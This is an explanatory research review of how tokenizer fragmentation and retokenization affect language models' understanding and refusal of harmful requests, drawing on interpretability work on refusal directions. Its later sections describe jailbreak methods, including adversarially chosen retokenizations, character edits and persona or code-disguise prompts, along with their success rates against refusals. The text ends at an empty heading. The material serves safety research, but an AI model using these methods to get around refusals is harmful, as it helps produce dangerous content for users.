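# How tokenizer fragmentation affects a model's recognition of harmful requests

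## Tokens, fragmentation and the signals behind a refusal

Tokenizer fragmentation is the splitting of a word into more or smaller pieces than usual before a language model processes it. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. The model receives each token as a single symbol from a fixed vocabulary, not as a series of letters. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of common words are single tokens. A misspelling, or an unusual way of splitting the same letters, replaces that one familiar token with several fragments that rarely appear side by side in the model's training data.

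Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but models decline a fragmented request less reliably than the same request in its ordinary form, even though they can often interpret it well enough to answer. Explaining this gap requires knowing how a tokenizer splits a word and what happens inside a model between reading a harmful request and declining it.

### How byte-pair encoding cuts a word

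Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. To build the vocabulary, the algorithm first splits a large body of text into bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one character). It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and joins that pair into a new token, which produces an ordered list of merges. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

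Take a toy tokenizer that has learned only four merges: t+a, b+l, bl+e and ta+ble.

| Merge applied | "table" | "tabel" |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | t, a, b, l, e | t, a, b, e, l |
| t+a | ta, b, l, e | ta, b, e, l |
| b+l | ta, bl, e | ta, b, e, l |
| bl+e | ta, ble | ta, b, e, l |
| ta+ble | table | ta, b, e, l |

The correct spelling becomes one token and the misspelling becomes four, although both contain the same five letters. Swapping the last two letters separates b from l, so the second merge cannot apply, and neither can the two later merges that depend on its result. A small typo near the end of a word can therefore prevent most of the merges that would form the whole word.

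BPE is deterministic, so a given string always yields the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization. Alqahtani and colleagues contrast this with Unigram, a probabilistic method that allows several valid segmentations of one string. Other sequences of tokens from the BPE vocabulary can usually spell the same string, and these are called non-canonical. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "cat" with its leading space, which could be one token, a space followed by "cat", or a space, "c" and "at".

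A string of n bytes has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring bytes, and each gap is either cut or not, so the string has up to 2^(n−1) segmentations. "Table" has four gaps and so 16 possible segmentations. A segmentation is valid only if every piece is in the vocabulary. The toy tokenizer has nine tokens (five letters and four merged pieces), which allow only seven of the 16. "Tab" followed by "le", for instance, is invalid because the toy vocabulary contains neither piece. Real vocabularies are far larger, and the number of valid segmentations still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

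### Two ways to fragment a word

An experimenter can fragment a word by retokenization or by a character edit. Retokenization splits the same string into different valid tokens without changing its bytes. A character edit, such as a misspelling, changes the bytes, and the tokenizer then splits the new string as usual. For example, ta, b, l, e is a non-canonical tokenization of "table", while ta, b, e, l is the canonical tokenization of the misspelling "tabel".

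Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, put the difference in terms of probability. They treat an input as a pair, the byte string x and the token sequence t, and factor its probability under the model:

$$P(x, t) = P(x)\,P(t \mid x)$$

Training text is almost always tokenized canonically, so P(t | x), the probability of a tokenization t given the string x, is concentrated almost entirely on the canonical sequence. Retokenizing a string makes P(t | x) tiny without changing P(x), the probability of the string itself. A misspelling lowers P(x) instead, and the misspelled string is still tokenized canonically.

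Any user can edit the characters in a prompt, and every typo is such an edit. Users of a chat website normally cannot retokenize a prompt, because a deterministic tokenizer converts whatever they type into its canonical tokens. Retokenizing requires passing token numbers directly to the model, which someone running a downloaded model can do. Experiments on retokenization are therefore less informative about everyday misuse than experiments on misspelling, but they are better controlled. Retokenizing leaves every byte of the text unchanged, so the meaning stays the same, whereas a badly misspelled word may be unreadable even to people.

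Researchers measure retokenization in two ways. Depth is the number of tokens added to the canonical tokenization, which Wolf and colleagues write as

$$d(t) = |t| - |t_c|$$

where t_c is the canonical sequence and the bars count tokens. The length ratio, which Zheng and colleagues use, divides the first count by the second. Cutting "table" into ta and ble gives a depth of 1 and a length ratio of 2; cutting it into single letters gives a depth of 4 and a ratio of 5. On longer texts the two measures drift apart. Four extra tokens in a prompt of 100 are still a depth of 4, but the ratio is only 1.04, so a result stated in one measure does not translate into the other without the length of the prompt.

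Both measures need segmentations to apply to, and a common source is BPE-dropout, a variant of BPE that skips each merge with probability p. If the toy tokenizer skips t+a and makes the other merges it can, "table" becomes t, a, ble, because the last merge requires "ta". At p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and higher values give finer pieces. Zheng and colleagues varied p from 0.1 to 0.9 to get tokenizations with a wide range of length ratios.

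### Reading and editing a model's internal state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass along one vector for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the stream at position i begins as the embedding of token i, a vector learned for that vocabulary entry, and each layer l adds two updates to it:

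$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention update draws on the current position and all earlier ones, while the MLP update (from "multilayer perceptron", a small neural network inside the layer) draws only on the current position. The pieces of a fragmented word start at separate positions, so only attention can combine them, which it does mainly in the early layers.

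Before a chat model receives the user's instruction, software wraps it in a template with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A few template tokens therefore separate the last token of the instruction from the last token of the whole prompt, and much of the research on refusal depends on comparing these two positions.

To find out what a vector contains, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector as input. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use a linear probe of the form

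$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top u + b)$$

where u is the vector under study, w and b are numbers fitted on prompts with harmful and harmless labels, and σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. They score it by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher value than a random harmless one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUC establishes that the information is there to be read. It does not establish that the model makes any use of it.

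Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal activation. An experimenter copies the activation from one run of the model into another and observes what changes. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation each token gets, copied the layer 16 residual vector at the final input token from a run on a harmful request into the same place in a run on a benign request. The model still treated the benign request as its task, but its reply was framed as a refusal. Whatever the vector encoded, its effect on refusal was separable from the model's recognition of what the user wanted.

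### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked for the internal cause of refusal in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer l and at every template position i after the instruction. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

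This method, called difference-of-means, gives one candidate vector per layer and position. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while disturbing other behaviour least.

Erasing the chosen vector's direction from the residual stream made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refuse far fewer of them. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B normally listed the health benefits of yoga, but with the vector added, it declined on the ground that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful". A single direction was thus close to both necessary and sufficient for refusal in all 13 models.

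Later work suggests that more than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found cones of directions that can each control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities and unclear requests. These directions differed, though the safety-related ones were closer to one another. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The single direction found by Arditi and colleagues is therefore best treated as a way to control refusal, not as a full description of how a model represents it.

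A second difficulty is that the vector might represent harmfulness, refusal, or a mixture of the two. It came from a contrast between harmful and harmless instructions, and the harmful ones are also the ones that models refuse. The yoga reply illustrates the problem, since the edited model both declined the request and called yoga dangerous.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a model's mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They collected harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, as well as harmful requests that it mistakenly answered and harmless ones that it mistakenly refused. They then tested whether the model's internal representation of each mistake was closer to those of the refused harmful requests or the answered harmless ones.

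How the vectors grouped depended on the token position. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay near harmful requests it refused, so the vectors grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the whole prompt, the same requests lay near harmless requests that the model answered, so the vectors grouped by what the model was about to do. The change happens across the few template tokens in between. The researchers first suspected that these tokens mattered because deleting them made models refuse harmful instructions much less often, as they explain in a LessWrong post also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*.

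The difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, taken at the end of the instruction, gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that in Meta's Llama 2, the cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. However, adding either vector to the model's activations on a harmless prompt can produce a refusal, so steering alone does not show that the two directions represent different things.

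To separate them, the researchers built a reply inversion task. They present a harmless request, such as a user wanting to make a cake, and ask the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. The normal answer is "No". If the added vector changes the model's assessment of the request, the answer should flip to "Certainly". If it only makes refusal words more likely, the answer should stay "No". The harmfulness direction flipped the answer, and the refusal direction generally did not.

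A reader of the LessWrong post objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to help. The researchers largely agreed, replying that "refusal direction" is a functional name and that the direction mostly prompts the model to produce refusal-like words. The same point applies to Weng and colleagues, who measure support for refusal by how strongly an internal state favours a set of refusal words over a set of compliance words. In this literature, a "refusal signal" is therefore mostly a tendency to begin a reply with refusal-like words.

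Distinguishing the two signals changes the explanation for some failures of safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness signal almost unchanged.

### How far the two signals come apart

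Measurements from 2026 support the separation, but its size varies with the layer, the position and the model. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and compared them layer by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between them peaks near layer 12, where the two directions are tightly coupled, and then falls through the late layers, roughly 20 to 28. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B has no such strong peak, and its cosine stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network before rising sharply at layer 28. A study that samples only one layer of Llama could therefore find the two directions nearly aligned or nearly independent, depending on the layer.

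The same researchers also took directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. At layer 27, the cosine between these harmfulness and refusal directions is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, the reverse of the models' order on the prompt side. Across five model families, the two reply-side directions were separate at the layers the method selected, while separation on the prompt side varied. The paper lists Qwen among the families whose prompt-side directions are more entangled, which is hard to reconcile with the low prompt-side cosines it reports for Qwen, so the ranking of families deserves some caution.

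Position matters at least as much as depth. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and the refusal direction further downstream. When both directions were taken at the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977. This high figure is weak evidence against Zhao and colleagues, because the two directions at that token come from overlapping sets of contrasting prompts, and Reblitz-Richardson calls their agreement close to tautological. In any later measurement, harmfulness and refusal directions built from nearly the same prompts at the same token will match regardless of what the model does.

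*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) measured how the residual stream shifts when a multilingual mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only some of its sub-networks) refuses. The shift was nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with cosines no larger than 0.10, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Adding the harmfulness direction at layer 10 raised the chance of refusal words, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Zhao and colleagues did get refusals by steering along the harmfulness direction, so how strongly the harmfulness signal affects refusal seems to differ between models or between ways of intervening.

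Model families also differ in what their refusals respond to. Reblitz-Richardson swapped internal components between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B and found that refusal responded to a narrow harm cue and to little of the broader moral content that the model used when judging right and wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on that broader content about as much as moral judgment did. If this holds up, splitting one telltale word into fragments might weaken refusal more in a model that relies on a narrow cue than in one that uses the broader content, though none of these experiments tested fragmentation.

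Weng and colleagues trace where the two signals come from. They compared 18 pairs of models, each with a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, and the same model after post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this separation. In all 18 pairs, however, post-training strengthened the refusal signal that MLP updates write into the residual stream for harmful prompts. The median share of this writing that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Models that reason before answering show the same division. Harmfulness stays readable throughout the reasoning, while strong refusal writing appears only just before the visible answer begins.

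Models learn to recognize harm from a very large and varied body of text, but they learn to act on that recognition in a later, narrower stage of training. Unusual input could therefore plausibly disrupt refusal before it disrupts recognition. Individual cases show that refusal can be disrupted late in the network. In *SafeDepth*, a probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946, yet running or skipping layer 21 could still change whether the model refused a request for a fake news report. The effect was selective, since 170 other pairs of refusals did not change.

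But some jailbreaks also weaken the harmfulness signal. Chua and colleagues compared three families of successful jailbreaks. Prompts that assign the model a persona left harmfulness high but suppressed refusal. Prompts that disguise a request as code suppressed both signals, and inside the model they looked much like benign prompts. Prompts that reword the request pushed harmfulness below zero while refusal stayed active, yet the model still complied, so neither signal alone determines whether the model complies. In all three families, some recognition of harm returned once the model was writing its reply, though only moderately for the code prompts.

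### Three places where recognition can fail

A fragmented harmful request has to pass through three steps before the model declines it, and it can fail at each.

The model may never reconstruct the word. If it does not combine the pieces "ta", "b", "l" and "e" into "table", it cannot identify the topic or judge whether the request is harmful. It should then also do badly on harmless questions about the same fragmented word.

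The model may reconstruct the word without recognizing that the request is harmful. It would then answer harmless questions correctly, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction would be weak.

Alternatively, the model may detect the harm but still not refuse. In that case, the harmfulness signal would be about as strong as it is for the ordinary spelling, but the refusal signal at the last prompt position would be weak. Restoring the refusal signal with an internal edit should then make the model refuse.

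Refusal counts cannot distinguish the last two cases. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) makes this point about harmful requests in general. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes it about encoded requests and adds that the two faults need opposite remedies. A model that has lost the harmfulness signal needs more or better safety data, whereas a model with an intact signal needs a repair to the step that turns the signal into a refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* used a probe fitted on other prompts to test which fault was present, but withdrew the result as unreliable.

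The three failures can also overlap, because all of these signals vary in strength. A word that the model has only partly reconstructed may produce a harmfulness signal too weak to trigger a refusal. An experiment that measures only one step would then make that step look like the cause.

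## Benchmark tests: how well models understand fragmented text

Researchers check whether models completely fail to understand fragmented words by giving a model the same harmless test twice, once in canonical tokens and once with the text split differently, and comparing the scores.

### Accuracy on twenty benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues made this comparison with three instruction-tuned models (trained to follow a user's instructions): Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Of the 20 benchmarks they used, eleven were multiple-choice tests, mostly of science, common sense and general knowledge, and nine required free-form answers, including mathematics problems and trivia. Each model received the questions in canonical tokens, in a random retokenization, and with one token per character.

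The random sampler makes every valid segmentation of a word equally likely. It counts the ways to segment the rest of the word after each possible first piece, then picks a first piece with probability proportional to its count. With the toy tokenizer described earlier, "table" can begin with "t", "ta" or the whole word, which leave three, three and one ways to finish. The sampler therefore picks "t" with probability 3/7, "ta" with probability 3/7 and the whole word with probability 1/7.

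The researchers report retention, a model's score on the altered tokens as a percentage of its canonical score, averaged over benchmarks.

| Model | Random tokens, all tests | Character tokens, all tests | Character tokens, multiple choice | Character tokens, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

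The models rank in the same order on ordinary accuracy, which suggests that stronger models handle fragmented text better. All three kept more of their performance on short-answer tests. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the models reply in canonical tokens even after a fragmented prompt, so a longer reply gives them more normal text to build on.

The results behind these averages vary widely. With random tokens, Qwen lost only 1.8 points on the harder of two sets of school science questions, but 16.8 points on a test of what a pronoun refers to. Retention also makes poor results on multiple-choice tests look better than they are, because guessing earns points. With character tokens, OLMo's accuracy on the easier science set fell from 85.4% to 36.4%, a retention of 43%. Those questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%, and OLMo kept only about a fifth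 of its margin over guessing.

Models generally lose more performance when text is split into smaller pieces. When Zheng and colleagues grouped their BPE-dropout tokenizations by length ratio, average retention fell as the ratio rose. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.003 on Kendall's τ, a measure of rank correlation).

The loss also depends on how the experimenter runs the test. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples in canonical tokens, followed by a question with about three extra tokens for every original one. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 5.2 points on six ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, but by 11.5 points on a word game about the letters inside words.

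### Tasks that improve with different token boundaries

Splitting text into single characters can make some tasks easier for a model. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B character tokens on three tasks that seemed likely to benefit from seeing how words are spelled. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters, from 49.7% to 57.4% at inventing phrases to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. But splitting does not always help with letters, and random splits lowered accuracy in the word game that Steger and colleagues used.

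The largest gain came in adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. The researchers instead grouped them from the right, as 8, 492, 079 and 913, so every boundary falls at a power of a thousand. Both versions have four tokens, which is a depth of zero. The gain is therefore evidence that the position of the cuts matters, but this comparison didn't test the effect of cutting numbers more finely.

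### Fluent answers appear during fine-tuning

The models in these tests had all been post-trained. To find out which stage of training made them robust, Zheng and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-2 and of Tülu 3, a family built on Llama. The first version is the base model. The next has had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example instructions and responses, and later versions add training on preferences and rewards.

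The researchers gave each version everyday instructions in character tokens and scored the replies. The spelling score is the share of a reply's words that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words. The base models scored at most 0.317 on spelling and 0.260 on a similar scale for grammar. When a user who liked to entertain asked one of them for a recipe, its reply was garbled but on topic, mentioning "gauests at your hoome". Much of the improvement came with SFT alone.

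Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama base model, changing one element of the training at a time. Standard SFT gave a spelling score of 0.786. The model stayed robust when they replaced the chat template with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels, and when they trained it to predict the instructions as well as the responses. The score fell to 0.070 when they joined the instruction and response with no formatting between them. It was also low, at 0.181, when they kept the template but filled the two turns with halves of a single response. The model apparently has to learn that its reply is a separate text from the prompt, with a clear marker between the two.

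Two further tests, using words from the same list of common English words, examined reading separately from writing. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B had to repeat a word given in character tokens, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so the base model's garbled replies do not come from a failure to recognize words. In the second, the model had to say which of two words was misspelled. One was a real misspelling in canonical tokens, and the other was the correct spelling in character tokens. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

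Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions recognize the words but treat the odd tokens as misspellings. A base model is trained to continue text in the same style, so it imitates the apparent mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in clean prose whatever the prompt looks like. The near-chance scores are consistent with this explanation, but a model that cannot judge spelling from separate characters would also score near chance. Comparing two words in character tokens, only one of them misspelled, would help distinguish the two explanations.

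Fine-tuning looks less helpful when text contains typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models on simulated keyboard slips in 12 languages. Instruction tuning raised accuracy on clean text, but the researchers warn that it may also make models more sensitive to typos. With about one typo for every ten words, the instruction-tuned Qwen models' average score on a reading comprehension test fell from just over 50 to around 45. These results are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues, who measured reply quality at each stage of training, while the typo study measured how much accuracy models lost.

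### Success rates across training stages

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed OLMo-2-7B through both pretraining and post-training. They used a measure called pass@retok, the chance that at least one of k retokenizations of a prompt leads to a correct answer. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any variation in its answers comes from the tokenization. If the researchers try n tokenizations of a problem and c of them succeed, then

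$$\text{pass@retok}(k) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and they average the result over all problems. Suppose that three of ten tokenizations succeed. The measure is then 0.30 for k = 1 and 0.53 for k = 2, although the model is no more reliable in the second case. A high value at large k therefore does not mean that a model behaves consistently.

On 164 short Python programming problems, with 151 tokenizations of each, the average failure rate fell early in pretraining, before step 100,000, and then sharply with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training reduced it further, and the final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. Throughout, the model failed less often on prompts with canonical tokenization, for which the researchers used random sampling to get varied answers.

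This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' view that SFT is important, but it is weaker evidence that SFT improves robustness specifically. Success on canonical prompts rose at the same stages, so much of the improvement may have come from the model getting better at programming. Jain and colleagues describe robustness to retokenization as tracking general competence, and they leave open why SFT raises both.

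The ability to read fragments begins to develop before SFT. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues placed a retokenized copy of a Wikipedia passage before the canonical version and told the model that the two texts were identical. They then measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each canonical token. The retokenized copy cut average surprisal from about 2.5 nats per token to about 0.06, which is like raising the typical probability of the correct token from 8% to 94%. The benefit grew during pretraining. Copying a passage this way requires matching fragments to whole words, but not understanding the passage.

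Jain and colleagues also compared retokenized prompts with prompts containing typos. On the programming problems, the prompts with typos led to correct answers more often, even though only retokenization leaves the text intact. The researchers suggest that changing the visible text leads the model to explore a wider range of solutions. But the typos may simply have been a milder change, since they altered one letter in each selected token, while retokenization could cut a token into many pieces, and the retokenized prompts were longer on average. Training text also contains typos, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues suggest may be why models handled realistic keyboard slips better than arbitrary letter changes.

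### Differences between languages

Most of these results are for English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. Random retokenization lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B by 23.8%, that of Qwen3-8B by 11.4% and that of Google's Gemma-3-12B by 9.9%. With character tokens, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Zheng and colleagues found that random retokenization in English lowered the same Llama model's average score by about 12%, roughly half the loss across the 27 languages, though they used different benchmarks.

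On a translated set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy in English stayed near its level with canonical tokenization however finely the researchers split the text, while its accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell further. Fragmentation also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B lost only 3.6 and 2.0 points on two Chinese benchmarks when it read one character at a time.

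Retokenized prompts are usually longer, and the extra length might itself lower accuracy. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test using only retokenizations within 5% of the canonical length. With the slightly longer ones, accuracy fell by 0.1 points in English, 5.3 in Arabic and 7.8 in Hungarian. The average fall across the 24 languages in this control was 2.8 points, or about 3.6% of the canonical score, whereas unrestricted random retokenization lowered the three models' scores on the same benchmark by 8.5% to 24.3%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come with longer and more finely cut prompts. The results only partly support Ghosh and Jyothi's conclusion that the gap largely persists and that moving the boundaries does much of the damage.

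Ghosh and Jyothi link robustness to how heavily a tokenizer already fragments a language, which they measure in tokens per word. Within English, models were more likely to answer a question incorrectly after retokenization if it had more tokens per word. The same tendency appears in Chinese and, much more weakly, in Basque and Italian. They acknowledge that they cannot separate this factor from others, such as the amount of training text in each language. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. They released the models in *TokSuite*, along with a benchmark of realistic text alterations in five languages.

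A small drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model is robust to fragmentation. Ghosh and Jyothi left several languages out of their main comparison because Qwen's ordinary tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has only about a dozen valid tokenizations under Qwen's vocabulary, compared with roughly 10^60 under Gemma's. Because Qwen's Gujarati input was already fragmented, switching to character tokens lowered its accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 10.4 for Gemma. Qwen was also less accurate than Gemma before the switch.

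In the multilingual results, performance fell more on short-answer tasks than on multiple-choice tasks, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found in English. The two studies used different short-answer tests, so the answer format probably doesn't determine how much performance a model loses. As expected, larger models lost less. On a reading task, the loss under random tokens was 14.6% for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% with 14 billion.

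### The effect of a single split

Benchmark scores average over many cuts at once. To measure individual cuts, Wolf and colleagues split one token at a time and recorded how well the OLMo-2-7B base model then predicted a fixed continuation of the text. The loss is the negative log-probability of that continuation y*, given the tokens t of the preceding text:

$$f(t) = -\log P(y^* \mid t), \qquad \Delta_i = f(t^{(i)}) - f(t_c)$$

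Here t^(i) is the canonical sequence t_c with one token split in two at position i. A positive Δ means the split made the continuation harder to predict.

The researchers tried every possible split in 20 constructed sentences, a total of 526 positions. The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats, which makes the continuation about 10% less probable, and 39.2% of the splits lowered the loss. The largest rise was 4.02 nats, from cutting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a river carving a canyon, which made the continuation about 56 times less probable. Among the splits that raised the loss, the most damaging tenth accounted for a third of the total increase.

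It is hard to predict which splits will do damage. Wolf and colleagues fitted a regression on seven features, including the word's frequency, its length and the position of the cut. The sentence a split came from explained 17.9% of the variation in Δ on its own, and adding the seven features raised this to 21.0%. Splits in Wikipedia prose gave results close to those for the constructed sentences, while splits in code did more harm, with a median rise of 0.29 nats.

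The researchers also made up to 20 splits in each of 16 sentences, following 50 random sequences of splits per sentence. The average loss rose with the number of splits in every sentence, but at different rates. An increase common to all sentences accounted for 36% of the variation in the results, differences between sentences for 43%, and the choice of which tokens to split for 21%. In nine sentences, each further split raised the loss by more than the one before, and in four it raised the loss by less. Two prompts with the same number of splits can therefore be affected to very different degrees.

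These measurements describe a base model, and fine-tuning changes which positions are sensitive. Wolf and colleagues found that most of this change happened during SFT in three model families. Only about 10% of the base model's pattern of sensitivity remained in Olmo-3, and 30 to 44% in OLMo-2 and Tülu 3. A split that does little harm in a base model may therefore matter in the chat model built from it.

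### What accuracy scores leave out

Good scores on fragmented text make it unlikely that models such as Qwen routinely fail to recognize the words, but they don't show that the models recognize every word. A benchmark question usually contains enough context for a model to answer even if it misreads a word or two, whereas the harmfulness of a request may depend on a single term. The word-repetition test comes closer to measuring whether a model recognizes individual words, but it used common words and a prompt with instructions to look for typos.

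Random retokenization also measures typical behaviour. Steger and colleagues treat accuracy under tokenizations chosen to cause errors as a separate question. As the "river" example shows, one cut can have an effect far above the median, and someone who selects tokenizations for their effect can look for such cuts.

Individual answers can also change when overall accuracy stays similar. Jain and colleagues found that retokenizing the prompt let OLMo-2 solve some programming problems it otherwise did not, but made it less reliable on many others. Such gains and losses can cancel out in an overall score, but when a model should always decline a request, no gain can offset a failure to decline it.

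A model that recognizes a fragmented word may still respond to it differently. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the base model correctly repeated more than 90% of fragmented words, but it replied to fragmented prompts with misspelled text. Supervised fine-tuning largely fixed this for ordinary questions by teaching the model to answer fluently whatever the form of the prompt. These results don't establish whether refusal carries over to fragmented prompts in the same way, and Wolf and colleagues caution that a model can understand retokenized text and still behave differently when it receives it.

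## Refusal tests: how often models still decline fragmented harmful requests

Wolf and colleagues tested whether refusal carries over to fragmented prompts by giving 200 requests from AdvBench to the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. AdvBench is a public collection of short requests that state their harmful aim openly. In the main comparison, the model always picked its most probable next token. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, then classified the replies. The unsafe response rate is the share of requests whose replies it classified as harmful.

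| Form of the request | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|
| Canonical tokenization | 0% |
| Eight random character substitutions | 19.5% |
| Random retokenization, 21 to 40 added tokens | 22.8% of attempts |
| Retokenization chosen to evade refusal | 40.0% |

The model never gave an unsafe reply to the ordinary version of a request. When requests were randomly retokenized, more than a fifth of attempts produced an unsafe reply, so the failure isn't limited to a few carefully selected tokenizations. For the last row, an automated search looked for tokenizations that made this particular model comply, and found them for 80 of the 200 requests. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) was the first paper to show that retokenization alone can make a model comply with requests it normally refuses.

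The two random conditions gave similar rates, but the rates aren't directly comparable. Eight substitutions probably add far fewer than 21 tokens to a request, and one rate is per request while the other is per attempt.

Retokenization isolates the effect of fragmentation better than character edits do, because it leaves the bytes unchanged. Character edits are more realistic because anyone can type them, but eight wrong letters in a one-sentence request can damage its meaning. When Wolf and colleagues applied the same noise to harmless prompts, the answers' word-overlap scores fell by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the safe replies to misspelled harmful requests may therefore occur because the model misread the request.

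### Results for other models

An appendix to the same study covers two smaller models and adds a search for character edits that evade refusal.

| Model | Canonical tokenization | Chosen retokenization | Chosen character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0% | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.0% | 38.5% | 8.5% |

The two searches had different budgets and the researchers scored replies of different lengths, so the figures can be compared within a column but not across a row. Gemma was about as vulnerable to retokenization as the other two models but resisted character edits much better, so resistance to one kind of fragmentation evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

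Fragmentation also makes some other jailbreaks more effective. One existing jailbreak produced unsafe replies from OLMo-2 on 12% of requests when used alone and on 68% when combined with a chosen retokenization. For Llama, the rate rose from 4% to 25%.

It is hard to predict which refusals retokenization will break. How firmly OLMo-2 refused a request in its ordinary form predicted this about as well as guessing (AUC 0.485). The prompt's sensitivity to single splits, which Wolf and colleagues measured (see the previous section), did slightly better (AUC 0.62 to 0.64). These AUCs predate a correction to the evaluation code, and the researchers have not recomputed them. If they hold, developers can't find the vulnerable requests by looking for hesitant refusals of ordinary text.

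### What the judges count as unsafe

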